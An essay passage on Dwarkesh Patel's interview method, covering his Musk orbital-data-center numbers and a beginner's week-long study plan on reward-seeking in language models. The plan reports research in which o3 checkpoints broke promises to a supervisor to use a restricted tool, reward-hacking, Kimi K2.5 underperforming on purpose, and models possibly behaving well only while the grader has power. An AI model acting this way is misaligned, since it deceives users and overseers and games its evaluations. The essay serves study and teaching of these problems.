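The spreadsheet helped most with the launches. Patel said that 100 gigawatts a year meant around 10,000 Starship flights, and Musk agreed. Patel could then ask what a launch every hour would look like and how many rockets it would take. Musk said 20 or 30 might be enough if each flew about every 30 hours, which works out to roughly one launch an hour. Later in the conversation, Musk gave his own figure of 100 kilowatts per ton, which is close to Patel's 85 watts per kilogram.

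### What specialists found later

Patel came away doubtful. He thought chips were much harder to make than solar panels, so it seemed unlikely that the world would have terawatts of chips and nowhere on Earth to power them.

Two detailed analyses from 2026 mostly agree. *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026) finds that chip production, not power, will limit AI for the next few years. It estimates that computing in orbit now costs more than four times as much as on Earth, and that the two will cost the same around 2040, or by the early 2030s if construction on Earth stalls.

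Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) is more favorable to Musk. It puts the break-even point at a launch cost of about $100 per kilogram, down from roughly $1,500 now, and concludes that launch costs could fall that far within three to five years. Even so, it concludes that orbital data centers are unlikely to matter much before 2030. Computing hardware makes up about two-thirds of its cost estimate for a grid-connected data center, close to Patel's 70%.

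Patel's satellite was probably too light. Forethought estimates 8.4 to 17.6 kg of solar panels per kilowatt, compared with Patel's 5, partly because cheap panels lose about 8% of their output each year and a satellite needs extra ones to compensate. Nishball and colleagues' launch cost for a small data center today implies only about 30 watts per kilogram, which would mean some 22,000 launches. Patel's radiator figure is more plausible, since Forethought's range is about 175 to 360 watts per kilogram.

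Both analyses also give more weight to chip failures than Musk did. Forethought assumes 9% of chips fail each year, so a satellite would lose 38% of its computing power in five years. Nishball and colleagues assume operators would need to launch about 20% more chips than they use.

Patel's spreadsheet left out permits for the rockets. American regulators currently allow 145 Starship launches a year, and 10,000 would be about 70 times that limit. When Musk complained about permits on the ground, a good response would have been to ask him about this limit.

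A reader commented on Patel's post that Patel had underrated Musk's case. The reader argued that the cost of the next site matters more than the average cost of energy, because the first solar farms get the best desert land and later ones get less sun, longer power lines and more lawsuits. Nishball and colleagues accept that power on Earth will get more expensive, but they compare it to oil, where rising prices made new sources worth developing. They think data center capacity outside China could nearly quadruple between 2026 and 2030.

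### When a guest can't answer

Patel wrote *The mission* between these two interviews. In it, he complains about questions that guests can't answer on the spot, some of which he says draw on several fields and need hours or days of calculation. He gets frustrated when historians and social scientists won't speculate about what their work implies for AI, but he admits it's ridiculous to expect this from a scholar who is thinking about AGI for the first time. He also wonders what hope the audience has if he has learned little himself.

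Some listeners replied that they learn from the questions themselves. They haven't spent a week reading, so a well-prepared question can teach them something even when the answer is disappointing. For example, in his first question to Musk, Patel explained in a few sentences why cheap energy alone doesn't justify moving a data center into space. The listeners' reply answers his worry about the audience well, but it doesn't help Patel learn more. One reader suggested that he exchange emails with a guest and turn them into an essay, which would give the guest time to think.

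Patel's own remedy is to write more essays and to arrive with a position that the guest can argue against. He already did the latter with Sutton, arguing that LLMs are a good foundation for RL. This led to a real argument, but he may have spent so long defending his position that he didn't understand Sutton's view until he wrote about it afterward.

Patel had done the calculation before he interviewed Musk, so Musk only had to accept or dispute the number. Patel did less well when he had no number. He asked why solving the problems of computing in orbit should be easier than building more gas turbines on Earth. Musk told him to try it and see, and said that turbines were sold out through 2030. Patel might have got further with an estimate of how quickly turbine manufacturers could expand.

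## How can someone new to AI safety use the method?

A sharp question names a claim, gives a reason to doubt it and asks for something that could settle the matter. A vague question can sound well informed without doing any of this. In *Behind the Scenes of My Interview Research Process*, the podcaster Joe Walker shows Matuschak his old notes for an interview with Nassim Taleb, who writes about risk. One of the questions is "What do you think of Eugene Fama's arguments on bubbles?" Walker says he wouldn't ask that today, partly because it doesn't explain what Fama, an economist, had argued. The question also gives no reason to doubt Fama's arguments, so almost any reply would count as an answer.

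Patel's November 2025 interview with Ilya Sutskever has a good example of each kind. Sutskever suggested building an AI that cares about all sentient life. He thought this might be easier than building one that cares only about humans, because the AI would be sentient too. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so this seemed a poor choice for anyone who wants humans to stay in control. Sutskever conceded that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion. He added that capping the power of the strongest systems would help, though he wasn't sure how to do it.

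Patel also asked how researchers should change training so that models learn as robustly as people do. Sutskever suspects that unreliable learning is also why models might fail to pick up human values, so the question matters for safety. He said he had a lot of opinions on it but couldn't discuss them freely.

Patel's objection started from something Sutskever had just said, and Sutskever could respond by thinking aloud. Answering the question about training would have meant revealing a method that Sutskever's company wants to keep secret, so better wording might not have helped. Patel could have asked what test result would convince Sutskever that a model learns as robustly as a person, which Sutskever could answer without revealing the method. Patel could also have made his objection sharper, since he didn't ask for anything that would settle it. He might have asked what the AI should do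 when trillions of AIs want one thing and humans want another.

### A week on reward-seeking

A beginner could practice the method on reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do what it believes its grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work. The main papers are recent, and researchers still disagree about how common reward-seeking is.

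This one-week plan is based on Patel's method, but he didn't write it. It takes about three hours each evening and requires enough Python to write a short program.

| Day | Task | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose what to read | A reading list that someone in the field has checked |
| 2 | Read the main paper slowly | A list of things not understood |
| 3 | Work through that list | About twenty flashcards |
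| 4 | Build the central idea from scratch | A toy RL program |
| 5 | Decide what the evidence supports | A one-page take |
| 6 | Look for the weakest points in the take | Five questions for an author |

The reading list for day 1 could be:

- Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a short account of an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), has the details.
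- Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), in which Teun van der Weij and colleagues describe mathematically why some traits spread during RL.
- *Physics of RL*, a simpler mathematical model of the same question.
- Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which argues that reward-seeking is only one of several motives that training could favor, and that it's far from certain any of them will arise.
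- vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, an attempt to repeat the experiment on another model.

The last two matter because a list made up only of people who agree would make the take too easy to write.

A learner can get the list checked by copying how Walker asked for help with Taleb. He told a statistics professor and some friends in finance how long he had and what level he wanted to reach, then asked which chapters mattered most and what he could leave out. A learner might write, "I have a week of evenings to work out whether RL makes models reward-seeking. Here are five things I plan to read. What would you drop, and what's missing?" Someone who knows the field can answer that in a couple of minutes.

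### Reading the main paper

It is hard to tell whether a model is reward-seeking because graders usually reward what developers want. A model that cares about the grader and a model that cares about the developers then behave the same way. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader:

1. They had an LLM write thousands of fake documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, the preferences are reversed.
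2. They took two copies of the same model and trained each on one set.
3. They gave both copies the same task and measured how differently they behaved.

In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it can't finish the task without that tool. The researchers ran it on two checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3, one from early and one from late in an RL run without safety training. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

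| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A beginner's list of things not understood might include these three questions, all of which the paper answers.

*Why not just tell the model what the grader wants?* A capable model may not believe a strange claim in its prompt, or may recognize the claim as a test and change its behavior.

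*Why do the documents give the leadership the opposite preference?* If they only said that the grader likes a certain style of code, the model might assume that users like it too and adopt the style to please them.

*Could the late checkpoint just be better at using what it has read?* If so, it should also have become more responsive to the documents about users and OpenAI's leadership. In tests of coding style, the researchers set these against each other and against a fictional EU law. Those gaps changed comparatively little during RL, while the gaps in favor of the grader grew.

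The researchers also checked their method on models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack, or get a high reward in ways the designers didn't intend. In the open model gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favor from 33 to 86 points. A version of another model, Kimi K2.5, changed far less, but Redwood thought it had learned to hack less thoroughly. These results are decent evidence that the test measures something real.

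### Flashcards and a toy program

Beginners easily confuse reward-seeking with reward-hacking. Meinke (2026), one of the paper's authors, separates them in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* with four cases that make good flashcards.

| | Reward-hacking | Not reward-hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A model fakes passing its tests because it expects a higher reward | A model decides not to fake the tests because it expects the grader to notice |
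| Not reward-seeking | An AI in a boat game spins in circles to collect points, with no idea what a grader is | A model solves the task as intended without thinking about reward |

One card could have the question "If a model avoids cheating because it thinks the grader would catch it, why is it still reward-seeking?" The answer is that its behavior depends on what it believes about the grader. Other cards should cover the experiment's design and the reason for each step, with only one or two for the numbers.

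On day 4, the learner can turn the policy-gradient example into a small program to explore whether varied training encourages reward-seeking. Action A becomes "work out what the grader rewards", and action B becomes "use the rule for this kind of task". Suppose the model chooses A in 10% of its first 1,000 attempts. Both strategies fail every time at first, and each use of a strategy lowers its failure rate by 1% of its current value. Practice with A improves it on every kind of task, but B has a separate rule for each kind, and practice with one rule doesn't improve the others.

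| Kinds of task | Uses of each local rule | Success of each local rule | Success of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | about 100% | 63% |
| 10 | 90 | 60% | 63% |
| 100 | 9 | 9% | 63% |

The policy gradient makes A more likely whenever A succeeds more often than the local rules. In this example, with the same total amount of training, RL on one kind of task discourages working out what the grader rewards, while RL on a hundred kinds strongly encourages it.

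This is a simple version of van der Weij and colleagues' main prediction. They expect that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training will favor strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. They also tested their framework on real models.

The learner can then change the program's assumptions to see whether the result holds. If a tenth of the practice with each local rule also helps with the others, the local rules succeed about 63% of the time on a hundred kinds of task, and A loses its advantage. The result therefore depends heavily on a number the learner made up. *Physics of RL* has a similar weakness and warns against taking its details too seriously. One reader pointed out that arithmetic is also useful across many tasks, and it isn't reward-seeking. The toy program would work the same way if action A were "do the arithmetic carefully".

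### A take and three questions

By day 5, the learner has to deal with conflicting evidence. vigji repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and didn't find the effect. Two days later, Meinke wrote that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. A short version of the take might be:

> RL on a wide variety of tasks makes LLMs more reward-seeking, so labs should test for reward-seeking during training as well as before release. The best evidence is o3, where the gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The failed replication on Olmo 3 suggests that some RL runs don't have this effect, perhaps because they are shorter or less varied. If another lab runs the same test on a leading model by the end of 2027, there is a 75% chance it will find a larger gap late in training than early.

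The 75% is only an example, but the take should include a number so the learner can later check whether it was too confident. The full page should also explain the experiment and give the best argument against the conclusion.

On day 6, the learner looks for answers that would change the take. Here are three of the five questions:

1. **For Højmark and colleagues:** "You found that o3 became more reward-seeking during RL, but a replication on Olmo 3 found no effect. Did Olmo fail to absorb the false beliefs, or did it believe them and ignore the grader?"

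If Olmo believed the documents but ignored the grader, the take should claim much less about models other than o3. If Olmo never believed them, the replication is weak evidence against the take, which can stay as it is.

2. **For Højmark and colleagues:** "You tested copies that you had trained on fake documents, but your conclusions are about the original models. Does that training change the late checkpoint more than the early one on unrelated prompts?"

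*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes how the team taught Kimi K2.5 that it would lose abilities if it scored too well on a test. The model sometimes believed it had already lost them and did badly on purpose. The team also says it never broadly compared the original and retrained models on unrelated tasks. If the late checkpoint changed more, some of the growth from 16 to 78 points could be a side effect, and the 75% should come down.

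3. **For van der Weij and colleagues:** "You predict that varied RL favors strategies that work across environments. Careful reasoning also works across environments. What experiment would show that variety increases reward-seeking in particular?"

   If varied training mostly improves careful reasoning, the take should stop blaming variety. It could still say that o3 became more reward-seeking during RL.

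The other two questions could be about safety training and motive. If safety training removes the effect, the take matters less for the models people use. It matters more if a model pleases its grader to protect some other goal, because that model could stop behaving well once the grader had no power over it. The experiment can't distinguish this motive from seeking the grader's approval for its own sake. *11 open empirical problems* suggests changing what the model believes about the grader's power and seeing whether its behavior changes.

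### What doesn't transfer

Six evenings come to about 18 hours. Walker usually studies for 8 to 14 hours a day in the last one to three weeks before an interview. For Taleb, he studied for about 100 hours in nine days, after roughly 90 hours of classes and tutoring. Patel also studies full time. Someone with a job can't match this, so a narrower topic makes more sense than a faster pace. Reward-seeking, unlike AI safety as a whole, is narrow enough to study in a week.

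The difference in access is harder to make up for. Patel has friends at the leading labs, and almost any expert will talk to him because the conversation may reach a large audience. Walker has some of these advantages too, since Taleb told him which chapter to start with. But Walker found one of his tutors by posting in a mathematics group chat and offering to pay, and the other was his aunt, a high-school mathematics teacher. A beginner in AI safety can also learn a lot from a graduate student or a good programmer.

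A reading group is probably the best substitute for Patel's group chat. Each member could bring one thing they didn't understand and one objection to the paper. The other members won't always know the answer, but they can often tell whether a question is confused. Walker's rule is to look things up before asking a friend, and to ask when he still doesn't get it or suspects his question makes no sense.

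Emailing an author is also more realistic than it may sound. *11 open empirical problems* includes an email address for people whose next project is one of its problems. Someone who is only curious has less claim on an author's time, so their email should be a few sentences long and ask one question that the paper doesn't answer.

Public comments can work just as well, and other people can learn from the reply. Under *Physics of RL*, a reader described three ways a health-coaching AI might behave: seizing control of its own reward, forcing its user to exercise, or giving helpful advice. The reader asked whether the post was separating the first from the other two. The author said no, because a reward-seeking AI might also give helpful advice. The reader was still confused and asked again, but the author had been able to point to the mistake because the reader had said exactly what they thought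 the post meant.

Publishing the take may also attract people worth talking to. Patel told Bricken and Douglas about a famous blogger who discovers a new writer perhaps once a year and said everyone else finds that writer about a week later. This is weak evidence, since Patel and the blogger wouldn't hear about good writers whom nobody noticed. Still, a public take gives an expert something specific to correct.

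### Asking questions and doing research

The one-week plan above teaches someone to ask good questions, which Patel considers much easier to learn than working in the field. Someone who finishes the plan should be able to decide whether to spend more time studying reward-seeking, and to have a useful first conversation with a mentor.

It can also be enough for some reporting and policy work. A journalist would know that the 87% came from a version of o3 without safety training and isn't the rate at which ChatGPT breaks promises. A policy adviser could ask a lab whether it tests for reward-seeking during training or only at the end, and what it would do if the gap grew. Both should still have a specialist check what they write.

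A week of reading won't prepare someone to run the experiment. *11 open empirical problems* explains how easily the training on fake documents goes wrong. Models that got too little of this training could answer direct questions about the grader but didn't recall that information while working on a task. When the models got too much, they started printing text that looked like the documents. Learning to recognize such problems and to tell a real effect from a mistake in the setup takes months of running experiments and having experienced people criticize them.

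Doing some of this work in public can also help a beginner get hired. In March 2025, Patel asked whether newcomers could still get noticed by solving an open problem in a public code project. Douglas said that Anthropic still looked for this when hiring. vigji attempted the Olmo replication while taking ARENA, a training course for technical AI safety work. He or she published the code, the documents and every test result. A learner who wants to go beyond asking questions could rerun that code and check whether Olmo had absorbed the false beliefs.
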